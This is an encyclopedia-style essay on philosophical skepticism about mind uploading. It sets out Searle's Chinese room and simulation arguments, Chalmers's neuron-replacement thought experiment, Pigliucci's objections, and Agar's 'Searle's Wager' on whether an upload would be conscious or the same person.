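# Skeptics of mind uploading: Searle, Pigliucci and the case that an upload would be unconscious or only a copy

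## What an upload is, and the two questions it raises

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for copying or moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Machines would record the structure and activity of the person's brain in great detail, and a computer would then run a model of it. The model would act through a robot body or in a virtual world. Writers call the result an upload or an emulation. Supporters hope for a life without disease or ageing, with backup copies in case of accidents.

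Skeptics doubt that a person who was uploaded would experience life as an upload. The American philosopher John Searle held that running a program does not produce a conscious mind, even if the program models a brain exactly. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science at the City University of New York, agrees, and adds that even a conscious upload would be only a copy of the person.

Much of the dispute is in one book, *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), which collects 21 chapters on uploaded and machine minds. The sixth, *Mind Uploading*, is by David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for the "hard problem" of explaining why brain processes come with experience at all. Pigliucci's reply comes directly after it, but Chalmers's chapter does not respond to Pigliucci's objections because it is an excerpt from a 2010 paper on the future of artificial intelligence that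 predates them. In the next three chapters, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider ask whether a person would survive uploading, Nicholas Agar calls the choice to upload imprudent, and Mark Walker discusses personal identity.

### How an upload would be made

Not every computer model of a person would count as an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this by reproducing the causal processes inside the target, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the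 diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the trace of that memory, if there was one. Philosophers tend to use "simulation" for any computer model of a thing, and Searle means his claim about simulated brains to cover emulations too.

Chalmers describes three uploading procedures. People commonly expect destructive uploading, in which the original brain does not survive, to become feasible first. In Chalmers's version, technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that also contains an accurate account of how neurons behave.

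Neuroscientists already do something like the first half of this to map the brains of dead animals. In the process Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers fix the tissue with chemicals and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. For a whole human brain, the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

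A wiring diagram alone is not enough to work out how the brain would run. Electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Modellers have to get that information elsewhere, usually from recordings of living brains. Nobody yet knows which details matter. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once could all matter.

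Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact and working. It requires a scanner that can follow individual neurons and synapses from outside the skull. Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon, and that is still true. Functional MRI, the standard way to watch a living human brain at work, tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons or electrical spikes. Electrodes and microscopes can, but they are invasive and cover only a small share of the cells in a large brain. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the plan is to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. A model built from that kind of data would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, not a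 copy of any one person's brain.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain a piece at a time while the person goes on living. The most discussed method is nanotransfer. A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns how that neuron responds to its inputs and which others it connects to, and takes over once it can imitate the neuron well enough. The robot might do the processing itself or send signals by radio to a computer elsewhere. The robots then move on to other neurons until no biological ones remain. The whole process could take hours or years. No such robots exist, but the procedure is important to the philosophical debate because there is no obvious moment when the old brain stops and the new one begins.

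Chalmers also mentions uploads made long after the original's death, either from a frozen brain or from records such as scans, video and writings. He thinks a superintelligent machine might reconstruct a person surprisingly well from good records. The diary example suggests a limit, since a person's writings contain much less information than the brain that produced them.

Uploading a human being is a long way off. The largest complete brain map to date, which an international team published in September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In people, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest volume mapped in comparable detail at about one cubic millimetre, around a millionth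 of the brain. Emulating a brain also takes more than mapping it. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) described even simulating a roundworm as an open problem, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation at "likely a few decades away".

The philosophers mostly set these difficulties aside. Chalmers supposes a perfect upload, in which each neuron, and each smaller or non-neuronal part that turns out to matter, has a counterpart in the program that duplicates its input and output. This assumes a computer can calculate what each part does. If some brain process is not computable, no program could be a perfect upload, and the question of what such an upload would be like does not arise.

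### Would it be conscious, and would it be you?

Someone considering uploading wants to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers splits this question in two. Would the upload be conscious, and would it be the same person as the original?

To be conscious, as the word is used here, is to have experiences. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. A perfect upload would, by definition, be intelligent and behave like the original. It would recognise the family, laugh at the old jokes and insist that it was conscious, because the original would have done so. The question is whether it would also have experiences. Chalmers points out that no instrument measures consciousness, and that we do not seem able to work out from a full physical description of a mouse what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything.

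Even if the upload has experiences just like the original's, it does not follow that the original person has survived. Chalmers asks you to imagine a twin whose brain and body match yours molecule for molecule. Because the twin's brain has the same organization as yours, we can assume that the twin has the same kind of conscious states. You and the twin are still two people. You would survive the twin's death, but you would die if somebody killed you and spared the twin, though it may be some comfort that a person so like you is still alive.

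The example depends on two meanings of "the same". Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, as two new copies of a book are, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. You and your perfect twin are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. A woman of seventy is hardly like the girl of seven she used to be, yet most people would say she is numerically the same person. An upload could match the original perfectly in memory and character, but that would settle only the qualitative question. Survival, as people ordinarily think of it, requires numerical identity. Some philosophers doubt that numerical identity is what people should care about, and that doubt becomes important once there are two candidates for being the original.

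### Rival theories of what makes a mind

Whether an upload would be conscious depends on what gives rise to consciousness. Functionalists say consciousness depends on causal organization, which is how the parts of a system affect one another and respond to the outside world, whatever those parts are made of. On this view, silicon could support consciousness as well as neurons do in animals if it had the same organization. A perfect upload would be a functional isomorph of the original brain, meaning that its parts would match the brain's parts one for one in what they do and how they affect each other.

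Chalmers expresses the functionalist claim by calling consciousness an organizational invariant, a property that any two systems with the same causal organization must share. Being a computer is an organizational invariant because a simulated computer still computes, but being wet is not, because a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Much of the dispute over uploading is about whether consciousness is more like computing or wetness.

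Functionalism in this sense is a claim about which systems have minds, and it leaves open what consciousness is. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, but that organization determines which systems have it.

The computational theory of mind is narrower than functionalism. Its defenders hold that mental processes are computations, so running the right program is enough for a mind. In *Would you upload yourself?*, Blackford argues that if minds are what happens when brains carry out certain complex computations, then powerful enough computers should be able to duplicate them. People often treat the two theories as one, which rarely matters, but they can lead to different conclusions about uploads. Suppose one patient's neurons have been replaced by tiny chips, each wired to its neighbours as the old cell was, and another patient's brain exists only as a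 program on a single large computer. A functionalist could accept that the first patient has a mind but doubt that the second does, because the computer's physical parts do not affect one another as the neurons did. Someone who holds the computational theory could not doubt it for that reason, since on their view running the right program is enough.

Searle's version of the biological view, biological naturalism, is that consciousness is a biological process that the brain causes, much as the stomach causes digestion, and that running a program does not produce it. On this view, consciousness depends on the brain's causal powers, meaning what the brain can bring about because of its physical makeup, and not on what someone could describe it as computing.

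The scope of the view is disputed. Chalmers defines biological theorists as people who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. In an introduction to the 2014 collection, Blackford reports that Pigliucci rejects this definition as too strong. Searle and Pigliucci both allow that some other kind of physical system might have causal powers like the brain's, and so might be conscious. They deny only that a digital computer could be conscious merely by processing information. This matters for the patients above, because a skeptic of this sort can deny that the program is conscious but allow that an artificial brain of the right material might be, whereas Chalmers's biological theorist has to deny both. But the skeptic must then explain which of the brain's physical features matter for consciousness.

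### Three possible answers

Together, the two questions allow three main answers. The first is that the upload talks and behaves like the original but experiences nothing. The question of identity then hardly comes up, since there is no conscious person for the original to be. The second is that the upload is conscious and has the original's memories and character, but is a different person. The third is that the upload is the original person, who has moved from a brain to a computer. Chalmers calls this view optimistic, and calls any denial that the upload is the same person pessimistic, whatever the reason for it. There are other answers too, for instance that survival comes in degrees.

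What is at stake depends on the procedure. If destructive uploading leaves only an unconscious machine, or a different person who sincerely believes that the operation worked, then the original person has died. After nondestructive uploading the original is still alive, and the pressing question is what the upload is owed, including whether it has any claim to the original's property and family. Gradual uploading is the hardest case for a pessimist to describe, because anyone who says that the person dies has to say when, or explain how a death can be spread over months.

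A skeptic needs only one of the two pessimistic answers to argue against destructive uploading. Pigliucci argues for both, and the arguments have to be judged separately. Even if Searle is wrong and running the right program could make a computer conscious, Pigliucci could still be right that the upload would be somebody else.

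## Searle: simulating a brain does not produce a mind

Searle addressed uploads most directly in a 2009 interview for the website Machines Like Us. Paul Almond (2009) asked him whether a computer simulation of a human brain, based on a scan down to its molecules or atoms, would be conscious and deserve anything like human rights. Searle replied that the amount of detail makes no difference. A computer could simulate the digestion of a pizza down to the last subatomic particle, but nobody would expect it to digest a real one. Similarly, nobody brings an umbrella because a computer is simulating a rainstorm. In his view, a simulated brain is also only a model of something that thinks.

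He had said much the same in *I Married a Computer*, his 1999 New York Review of Books review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected people to "download" themselves onto faster and more durable hardware within a few decades. Searle thought anyone seriously considering this should ask whether the hardware would be conscious. Kurzweil answered that the machines would insist they were and that people would come to accept it. Searle pointed out that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

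Searle accepts that an emulation could behave like the original. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, because he thinks brains depend on physics that no computer can calculate. When Almond described a simulated person who begs not to be switched off and fools people on the phone, Searle agreed that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life. He thinks that once we know a machine works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness.

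### The Chinese room and the water pipes

The comparison with rain and digestion works only if thinking is like them. Searle believes it is, mainly because of a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for which Chinese symbols to pass back, identifying them purely by shape. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them, and the symbols he returns are the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

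He later condensed the argument into the slogan "syntax is not semantics". Syntax means rules for handling symbols by their shape, and semantics means what the symbols are about. A program consists entirely of syntax, because it would be the same program whatever its symbols stood for. Thoughts have semantics. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Searle takes the room to show that syntax alone cannot produce semantics. If he is right, running a program cannot by itself produce thoughts.

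Philosophers before Searle had doubted that the right organization was enough for a mind. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another, and Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to work like a brain. As *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out, Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the system to carry out the steps. The man in the room can tell that he doesn't understand Chinese, while an outsider can only guess whether a nation has a mind.

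An upload would copy the brain's own processes, unlike that rule book. Searle also considered this case in 1980, as the brain simulator reply. Critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker follows a story and answers questions about it. They argued that anyone who denied that this machine understood Chinese would also have to deny that the speaker did.

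Searle answered by imagining that the man in the room operates an elaborate system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it obvious that the pipes don't either. If someone objects that the man and the pipes together understand it, Searle replies that the man could in principle memorize the whole network and do the firings in his imagination without understanding Chinese. Searle thinks the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's power to cause mental states.

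In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle used the example of cocaine to argue that simulating a brain does not produce a mind. He imagined a computer built from old beer cans, arranged to match the brain's synapses and bombarded with ping-pong balls to match cocaine's effect on the brain chemical norepinephrine. No neurobiologist, he wrote, would seriously believe that the cans must be feeling high.

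These examples depend on the reader finding it incredible that pipes or cans could have a mind. That reaction is a poor guide, because brain tissue does not look like a promising material either. We know that it can support a mind only because we have brains ourselves.

Another limit of the Chinese room is that it concerns understanding, while people considering an upload worry about experience. In an exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that his argument was about semantics, and that the man does not understand Chinese either consciously or unconsciously. But some conscious states are not about anything, and Searle gives undirected anxiety as an example in a note to the 1980 paper. His argument that syntax is not enough for semantics does not cover such states, so for them he has to rely on his biological naturalism. A program specifies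 only how to handle symbols, so he sees no reason to expect it to cause experiences as the brain does.

### Is the man the right place to look?

The most common objection to the Chinese room is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Kurzweil used it in a letter to The New York Review of Books answering Searle's review. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing patterns of symbols on a huge amount of paper, so we shouldn't expect the man to find it in his own head.

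Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does every step in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and Searle argues that he still doesn't understand Chinese.

This assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would too. Almond suggested that the man might house two minds. He might give different answers when asked in English and then in Chinese which party he would vote for. Searle called this a "desperate maneuver", because the supposed Chinese speaker would be no more able than the man to attach meaning to the symbols. In 1980 Searle had written that the man's English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

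This argument is more convincing for a rule book than for an emulated brain. In a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain, the processes that respond to the word for hamburger would be linked to those active in seeing, smelling and remembering hamburgers. If the upload had a robot body, real hamburgers could set these processes off. Searle anticipated the robot and said that a camera would only send the man more symbols he can't read. But this again concerns what the man knows, and defenders of the systems reply never claimed that he understood anything. Neither side has an independent test for understanding, and Searle complains that the defenders have only the system's behaviour to go on.

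Kurzweil also argued that Searle's reasoning would deny understanding to brains. In excerpts that Amara Angelica posted to a mailing list in 2001 (*Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*), he rewrites Searle's description of a computer shuffling meaningless symbols, replacing "computer" with "human brain" and the symbols with concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. On that reasoning, the brain would understand nothing, because a chemical concentration means nothing in itself.

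Searle can reject the substitution. He starts from the fact that brains produce understanding, and he doesn't hold that a system made of mindless parts must be mindless. Neurotransmitters act on cells through their chemistry, whether or not anyone treats them as symbols, and he claims only that following a program doesn't guarantee understanding. Kurzweil's charge does defeat the cruder argument that a computer doesn't understand because we can see nothing inside it that understands, since we could see no such thing inside a brain either.

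### Does a computer compute if nobody is watching?

By the early 1990s Searle thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by taking for granted that computers really do run programs. He says that computation, like money and marriage, exists only because people treat certain things in certain ways, whereas mass and digestion would exist even if nobody had ever thought about them. If you type 1+1 into a pocket calculator and it displays 2, the device itself only goes through a series of electrical changes, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. His only exception is a computation that someone carries out consciously, such as adding 1 and 1 in their head.

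Consciousness cannot depend on an observer in this way, because you are conscious whatever anyone else thinks. So if running a program is a matter of interpretation, being conscious cannot consist in running a program. Searle told Almond that the computational theory of mind, which he calls Strong AI, is therefore incoherent rather than false.

A more extreme version of the argument uses a wall. On some definitions, an object runs a program if its physical states can be matched with the program's steps. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the steps of a word processor, or of an emulation of your brain. If every wall runs every program, running a program can't be what distinguishes a mind from a wall. Moravec accepts that a rock is conscious under some interpretations, but says these are too complex for us to use, so we never notice the minds involved.

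Searle does not rely on this version. He told Almond that the wall is not a serious problem, because we can require a program's steps to be causally related in the machine that runs it. Random molecular motion would not meet that condition. He still maintains that computation is observer-relative, and compares it to being a knife. People decide what counts as a knife, but not just anything can function as one.

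This concession weakens the argument considerably. If a machine needs a certain causal structure to run an emulation, any machine running one has that structure whether or not anyone is watching. A functionalist can accept that observers decide what counts as computation and still say that consciousness depends on the causal structure. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a related objection in his reply to Searle's 1990 letter in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws, including digestion, but that this doesn't make the thing simulated a computer, since you can't use a digestive tract to simulate the weather.

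The functionalist would still have to show that the machine's causal structure matches the brain's in the ways that matter, and that match is open to doubt when the whole emulation runs on a single large computer.

### What Searle allows

Searle has consistently denied believing that only living tissue can be conscious, although critics often attribute this view to him. Kurzweil accused him of believing that "you can't be conscious if you don't squirt neurotransmitters". In 1980 Searle wrote that Martians might have minds even though their brains were made of different stuff. An artificial heart can pump blood without being made of muscle, and an aeroplane can fly without feathers, although it must share with birds the power to overcome gravity. Searle argues that an artificial brain made of completely different materials could likewise be conscious, as long as its causal powers were at least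 equal to the brain's power to produce consciousness.

Searle does not claim to have proved that no computer is conscious. A machine that runs a program might also think, but because of its physical makeup rather than the program. In his 1999 review he admitted that he couldn't prove his chair was unconscious, but he thought that what we know of neurobiology ruled out consciousness in both the chair and the computer.

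Searle's argument applies whether or not the scan destroys the brain, because it concerns only the system that results. If an emulation runs as a program on an ordinary digital computer, Searle sees no reason to expect it to be conscious, however detailed the scan. The same is true of gradual uploading if the tiny robots end up handing all the processing to such a computer. Using an artificial neural network wouldn't help, he says, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

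Gradually replacing the brain with working artificial parts could be different from simulating it. Kurzweil pointed out that cochlear implants already duplicate part of the auditory system, and asked what would stop us from replacing the rest of the brain the same way. Searle replied that this means giving up the claim that computation is all that matters. He has no objection in principle to parts that duplicate the brain's causal powers. But parts that only produce the right outputs might not preserve consciousness, a possibility he explored in a thought experiment about silicon chips.

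The two are hard to tell apart. We know what a heart does, so we can check whether an artificial one does it. By Searle's own account, we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, so we don't know how far consciousness depends on a particular kind of biology. Maynard Smith asked him what consciousness depends on, if not what the brain's units are made of or how they are arranged. Searle calls the answer "causal powers" and leaves biologists to find out what those are. Until they do, his theory can't help someone choose between two brain implants that work equally well.

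### Is consciousness more like rain or computing?

Kurzweil objected that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest a pizza, and that he meant not a simulation of the brain but a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of it. In the same 1999 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that this phrase is ambiguous. His pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him at producing answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

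Chalmers has a better reply. He contrasts wetness with computing to show that a simulation can share some of the original's properties and lack others. Simulation does not reproduce rain or digestion, but these examples don't show whether it can reproduce consciousness. "Simulation is not duplication" therefore fails as a general rule, and Searle needs the Chinese room or the argument about observers to show that it holds for minds.

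Searle could use his argument that computation is observer-relative against Chalmers's example of the simulated computer. If computation exists only relative to an observer, then a simulated computer is a computer only in the sense that people can use it as one, and Chalmers has not identified a natural process that still occurs when simulated. But this reply is only as strong as the claim that computation is observer-relative, and that claim has little force against a functionalist after Searle's concession about causal structure.

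In *The causal topography of cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues against Chalmers without mentioning observers. He says a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house, because heating is a physical process, not a computational one. He thinks the same is true of thinking, and that people can imagine otherwise only because thinking is invisible to everyone but the thinker. That invisibility may explain why people would easily make such a mistake, but it does not show that they are mistaken. We can check whether a house is warm with a thermometer, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an upload is conscious, which is why Chalmers also needs a positive argument that consciousness goes with organization.

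### Searle's Wager

Someone offered an upload might have to decide before philosophers have settled these questions. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks the uncertainty is a reason to refuse. He presents the choice as a bet, which he calls Searle's Wager after Pascal's wager about belief in God. He assumes uploading destroys the original brain, which gives four possible outcomes.

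| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | A. You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact, but miss out on greater ones. | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid being replaced by an unconscious machine. |
| **You upload** | C. You live longer, free of disease and with a much more powerful intellect. | D. You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you. |

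The table leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, which would add to the risk.

Agar suspects that most philosophers of mind agree with Kurzweil. He argues that they should still take seriously the possibility that they are wrong, because intelligent people have considered the same arguments and agree with Searle. Asking existing uploads whether they are conscious would not settle the question, since they would say yes either way. A person who is 80 percent sure that computers can think should therefore accept a 20 percent chance that uploading is fatal. Agar says that a 20 percent chance, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational.

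The percentage alone does not establish that. If we count death as worth zero and multiply values by probabilities, an 80 percent chance of outcome C is better than a certainty of A or B whenever life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times as much as life with an enhanced brain. So Agar also has to argue that the gain from uploading would be modest. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass, before uploading arrives. People who could upload would then already expect very long and healthy lives, so they would have much more to lose than we do.

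He adds that the extra benefits of uploading would matter less to them than their size suggests, just as most people don't value $100 million a hundred times as much as $1 million. He makes an exception for people dying of an untreatable disease, who might have little to lose.

In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2011) objects to the version of the wager in Agar's earlier book, where Agar wrote that it requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. Levy argues that a rule against actions that might cause death can't guide anyone, because it covers too many actions. According to the philosopher John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Levy's examples include crossing the road and having the partial brain implants that Agar seems to approve of. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar recognizes.

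Levy also objects, as Danaher describes in a companion piece for IEET, that Agar changes his point of view halfway through. Agar considers the risks as they would look to people with centuries ahead of them, but the benefits as they look to us. Another $1 million is worth little to a multimillionaire, but $100 million might be worth a gamble. Similarly, people who already had long lives and enhanced brains might think the benefits only uploading could add were worth the risk.

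Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the probabilities matter but maintained that the risk is still too high to be reasonable. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is true, but he would not bet his life on it for a small cash prize. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. It also assumes that the prize is small, which is part of what Agar and Levy disagree about.

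## Pigliucci against Chalmers: would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers admits that nobody can explain how a computer could be conscious. But nobody can explain how a brain could be either, and he knows of no difference in principle that would let brains but not computers be conscious. He thinks we should assume that both can be until somebody finds such a difference. To support this, he asks what would happen to someone's experience during a gradual upload.

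### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon devices. Each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would have. The neurons around it carry on as before, so you behave just as you would have without the surgery. If you said you were conscious beforehand, you go on saying so, even after the last biological neuron is replaced.

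Your experience might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end all of it. Chalmers responds by replacing that neuron in ten or more smaller steps. Either your experience fades over those steps, or it vanishes at one of them and he divides that step again. If it never faded, however small the steps, all your experience would have to depend on one minute part of one cell. In a two-part review of the debate for IEET, Danaher adds that people lose brain cells all the time without losing consciousness.

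If your experience faded, you might see only in black and white halfway through the process, yet still describe the colours of a sunset correctly. You would probably not believe anything had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person who functions normally could be so badly out of touch with their own experience. He concludes that experience most likely stays throughout, so the finished silicon brain and any other functional isomorph of the original are conscious.

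An upload might be conscious and still have experiences unlike the original's. Chalmers addresses this with a companion argument called "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). In this thought experiment, a switch passes control of your body between your brain and a silicon duplicate. If red looked different to the duplicate, the colours you saw would change with every flip of the switch, and you would never notice. Chalmers thinks this is also too strange to believe.

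Chalmers predicts that few people will doubt that partial uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives who behave normally after the surgery. He is probably right about what people will believe, but their belief wouldn't show that partial uploads are conscious. Danaher points out that we don't doubt the experiences of people with cochlear or retinal implants. But those implants send signals to a biological brain, so they aren't evidence that silicon could replace the parts of the brain that experience depends on.

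### Searle's silicon chips

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle describes a similar operation. Your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex and add more as the damage spreads. The chips might restore your sight and leave your mind as it was. Searle also imagines a case in which your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to say that you are blind, but you hear your voice, which you no longer control, say that you see a red object.

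Searle and Chalmers draw opposite lessons partly because they ask different questions. Searle wants to show that behaviour does not guarantee experience, so he needs only a possible case. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for replacement to turn everyone into "zombies" who behave like us and experience nothing, but he asks which outcome is likely.

Searle's patient notices the loss and is horrified, while Chalmers's patient believes all is well. If the chips are perfect substitutes, it is hard to see how Searle's patient could notice. The thought "I am going blind" would normally involve some change in brain activity, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if the patient could see. The thought would have to occur without that change, which is awkward for Searle because he believes that brains cause thoughts. A skeptic does better to suppose that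 experience fades without the patient noticing.

### Does Chalmers assume what he wants to prove?

Danaher suspects that Chalmers has to presuppose functionalism to call fading implausible. Block, who imagined the population of China working like a brain, makes the same charge. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes Block's point to be that if consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, the patient's experience would change as the surgery went on. Seth adds that the patient might not notice, because a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is skeptical of both sides. He argues that the patient's testimony is worthless as evidence, since perfect substitutes would produce the same reports whether or not the patient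 was still conscious.

The charge is only partly fair. Chalmers assumes that people who function normally cannot be hugely wrong about their own experience, not that organization determines experience. But a skeptic has a reason to think this case is an exception. On the biological view, the surgeons remove the biology that the patient's feelings depend on but preserve the organization that determines what the patient says. We ordinarily trust what people say about their experiences, but all of those people have had living brains. Chalmers has shown that the biological view has a strange consequence, which might persuade someone who is undecided, but he has no further argument against someone who accepts that consequence.

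Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, decisions and speech. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in January 2026, he said that machines might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. In the same way, the fading patient might still be able to reason and talk about the sunset after the experience of it had gone.

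### Pigliucci on computation

Pigliucci begins his reply with the computational theory of mind because he thinks conscious uploads are possible only if it is true. Danaher finds four reasons in the chapter for doubting that an upload would be conscious, two of which are objections to this theory.

The first comes from Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped found the theory and later complained that others had taken it too far. Fodor distinguished modular mental processes, which do a specialized job with limited information, from global ones, which can draw on anything a person knows. In a passage that Danaher quotes from page 123 of the collection, Pigliucci says that only modular processes are computational in a strong sense. He counts consciousness as global and so concludes that the theory must be incomplete.

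Danaher calls this little more than an appeal to authority. Pigliucci gives none of the detail of Fodor's argument and does not mention the published reply by the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work Fodor was criticizing. The argument also doesn't apply to Chalmers's kind of upload. Fodor doubted that all thinking consists of following rules for handling symbols, but an emulation doesn't need rules for thinking, because it calculates what each neuron does. A computer might be able to make those calculations even if Fodor was right about thinking.

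While preparing the chapter, Pigliucci wrote in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories* (2013) that Searle had been essentially right. He cited the failures of artificial intelligence since 1980, including IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which could not answer questions that required a subtle understanding of human culture. That evidence is now weaker, because language models are good at explaining the ironies of *Hamlet*, as Schwitzgebel observes. It was also weak evidence for followers of Searle, who hold that a machine could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing. On that view, a machine's mistakes tell us little about whether the right program would produce understanding.

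Pigliucci's second reason concerns the Church-Turing thesis, which dates from the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite set of rules for handling symbols. The thesis is that such a machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, meaning one a clerk could complete by following instructions without insight. This leaves open whether brains do things that no Turing machine could reproduce. Many people nonetheless take the thesis to mean that a computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. In another blog post from 2013, Pigliucci follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in calling this a mistake, and names Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland among the philosophers who have made it.

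Pigliucci is right about the thesis, but Chalmers doesn't rely on it. Chalmers says he is assuming that the brain's relevant parts are computable. To refute this, Pigliucci would need evidence that one of those parts is not computable. A commenter on the blog post *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) points out that nobody has found a problem that brains can solve and computers provably cannot. Danaher replies that a computational theory need not be about digital computers, since analogue machines compute too. That may save the theory, but it doesn't help someone who plans to run an upload on a digital computer.

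The best case for Pigliucci here may be that a digital computer can only approximate some of the brain's processes. Seth's examples include continuous quantities, randomness and chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. An emulation would therefore drift away from what the original brain would have done. This need not matter much for consciousness, because a brain that started again from almost the same state would drift too.

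Pigliucci's third reason is his version of Searle's argument about simulation. He points out that a computer model of photosynthesis, however accurate, produces no sugar. Danaher agrees that people can easily mistake a simulation for a working substitute, but we cannot tell from the example which an emulated brain would be.

### Can anything else do a neuron's work?

Danaher thinks Pigliucci's last reason is much stronger. In a passage from page 125 that Danaher quotes, Pigliucci points out that neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, which they could not do if their chemistry were too different. He compares this with life, which on Earth is always carbon-based. He thinks silicon is the only other element that could form molecules complex enough for living things. He writes that silicon neurons "might or might not" work as well as ours, and he considers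 this a question for experiment.

Blackford notes that Pigliucci objects to Chalmers's definition of the biological view. Pigliucci argues only that nobody should assume non-biological materials can support consciousness until someone has shown that they can.

Danaher rejects the comparison with life, because he thinks wholly digital organisms could be alive, but he accepts the point about neurons. Engineers can check from the outside that an artificial heart works, but they can't check for consciousness that way. If they copied every detail of a brain, they would just be making another biological brain, but any detail they left out might be necessary for consciousness.

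The objection disputes Chalmers's assumption that someone could build a perfect substitute for a neuron. If the substitutes are imperfect, the patient's behaviour may change during the surgery. Fading consciousness would then be less strange, because the patient might notice it and complain.

In Danaher's reconstruction, Pigliucci argues that nobody could make a conscious upload without knowing how to build a functional isomorph of a brain, which nobody knows how to do. That ignorance doesn't make conscious uploads impossible, but it does mean that anyone offered an upload would have little assurance that the engineers had copied the right things.

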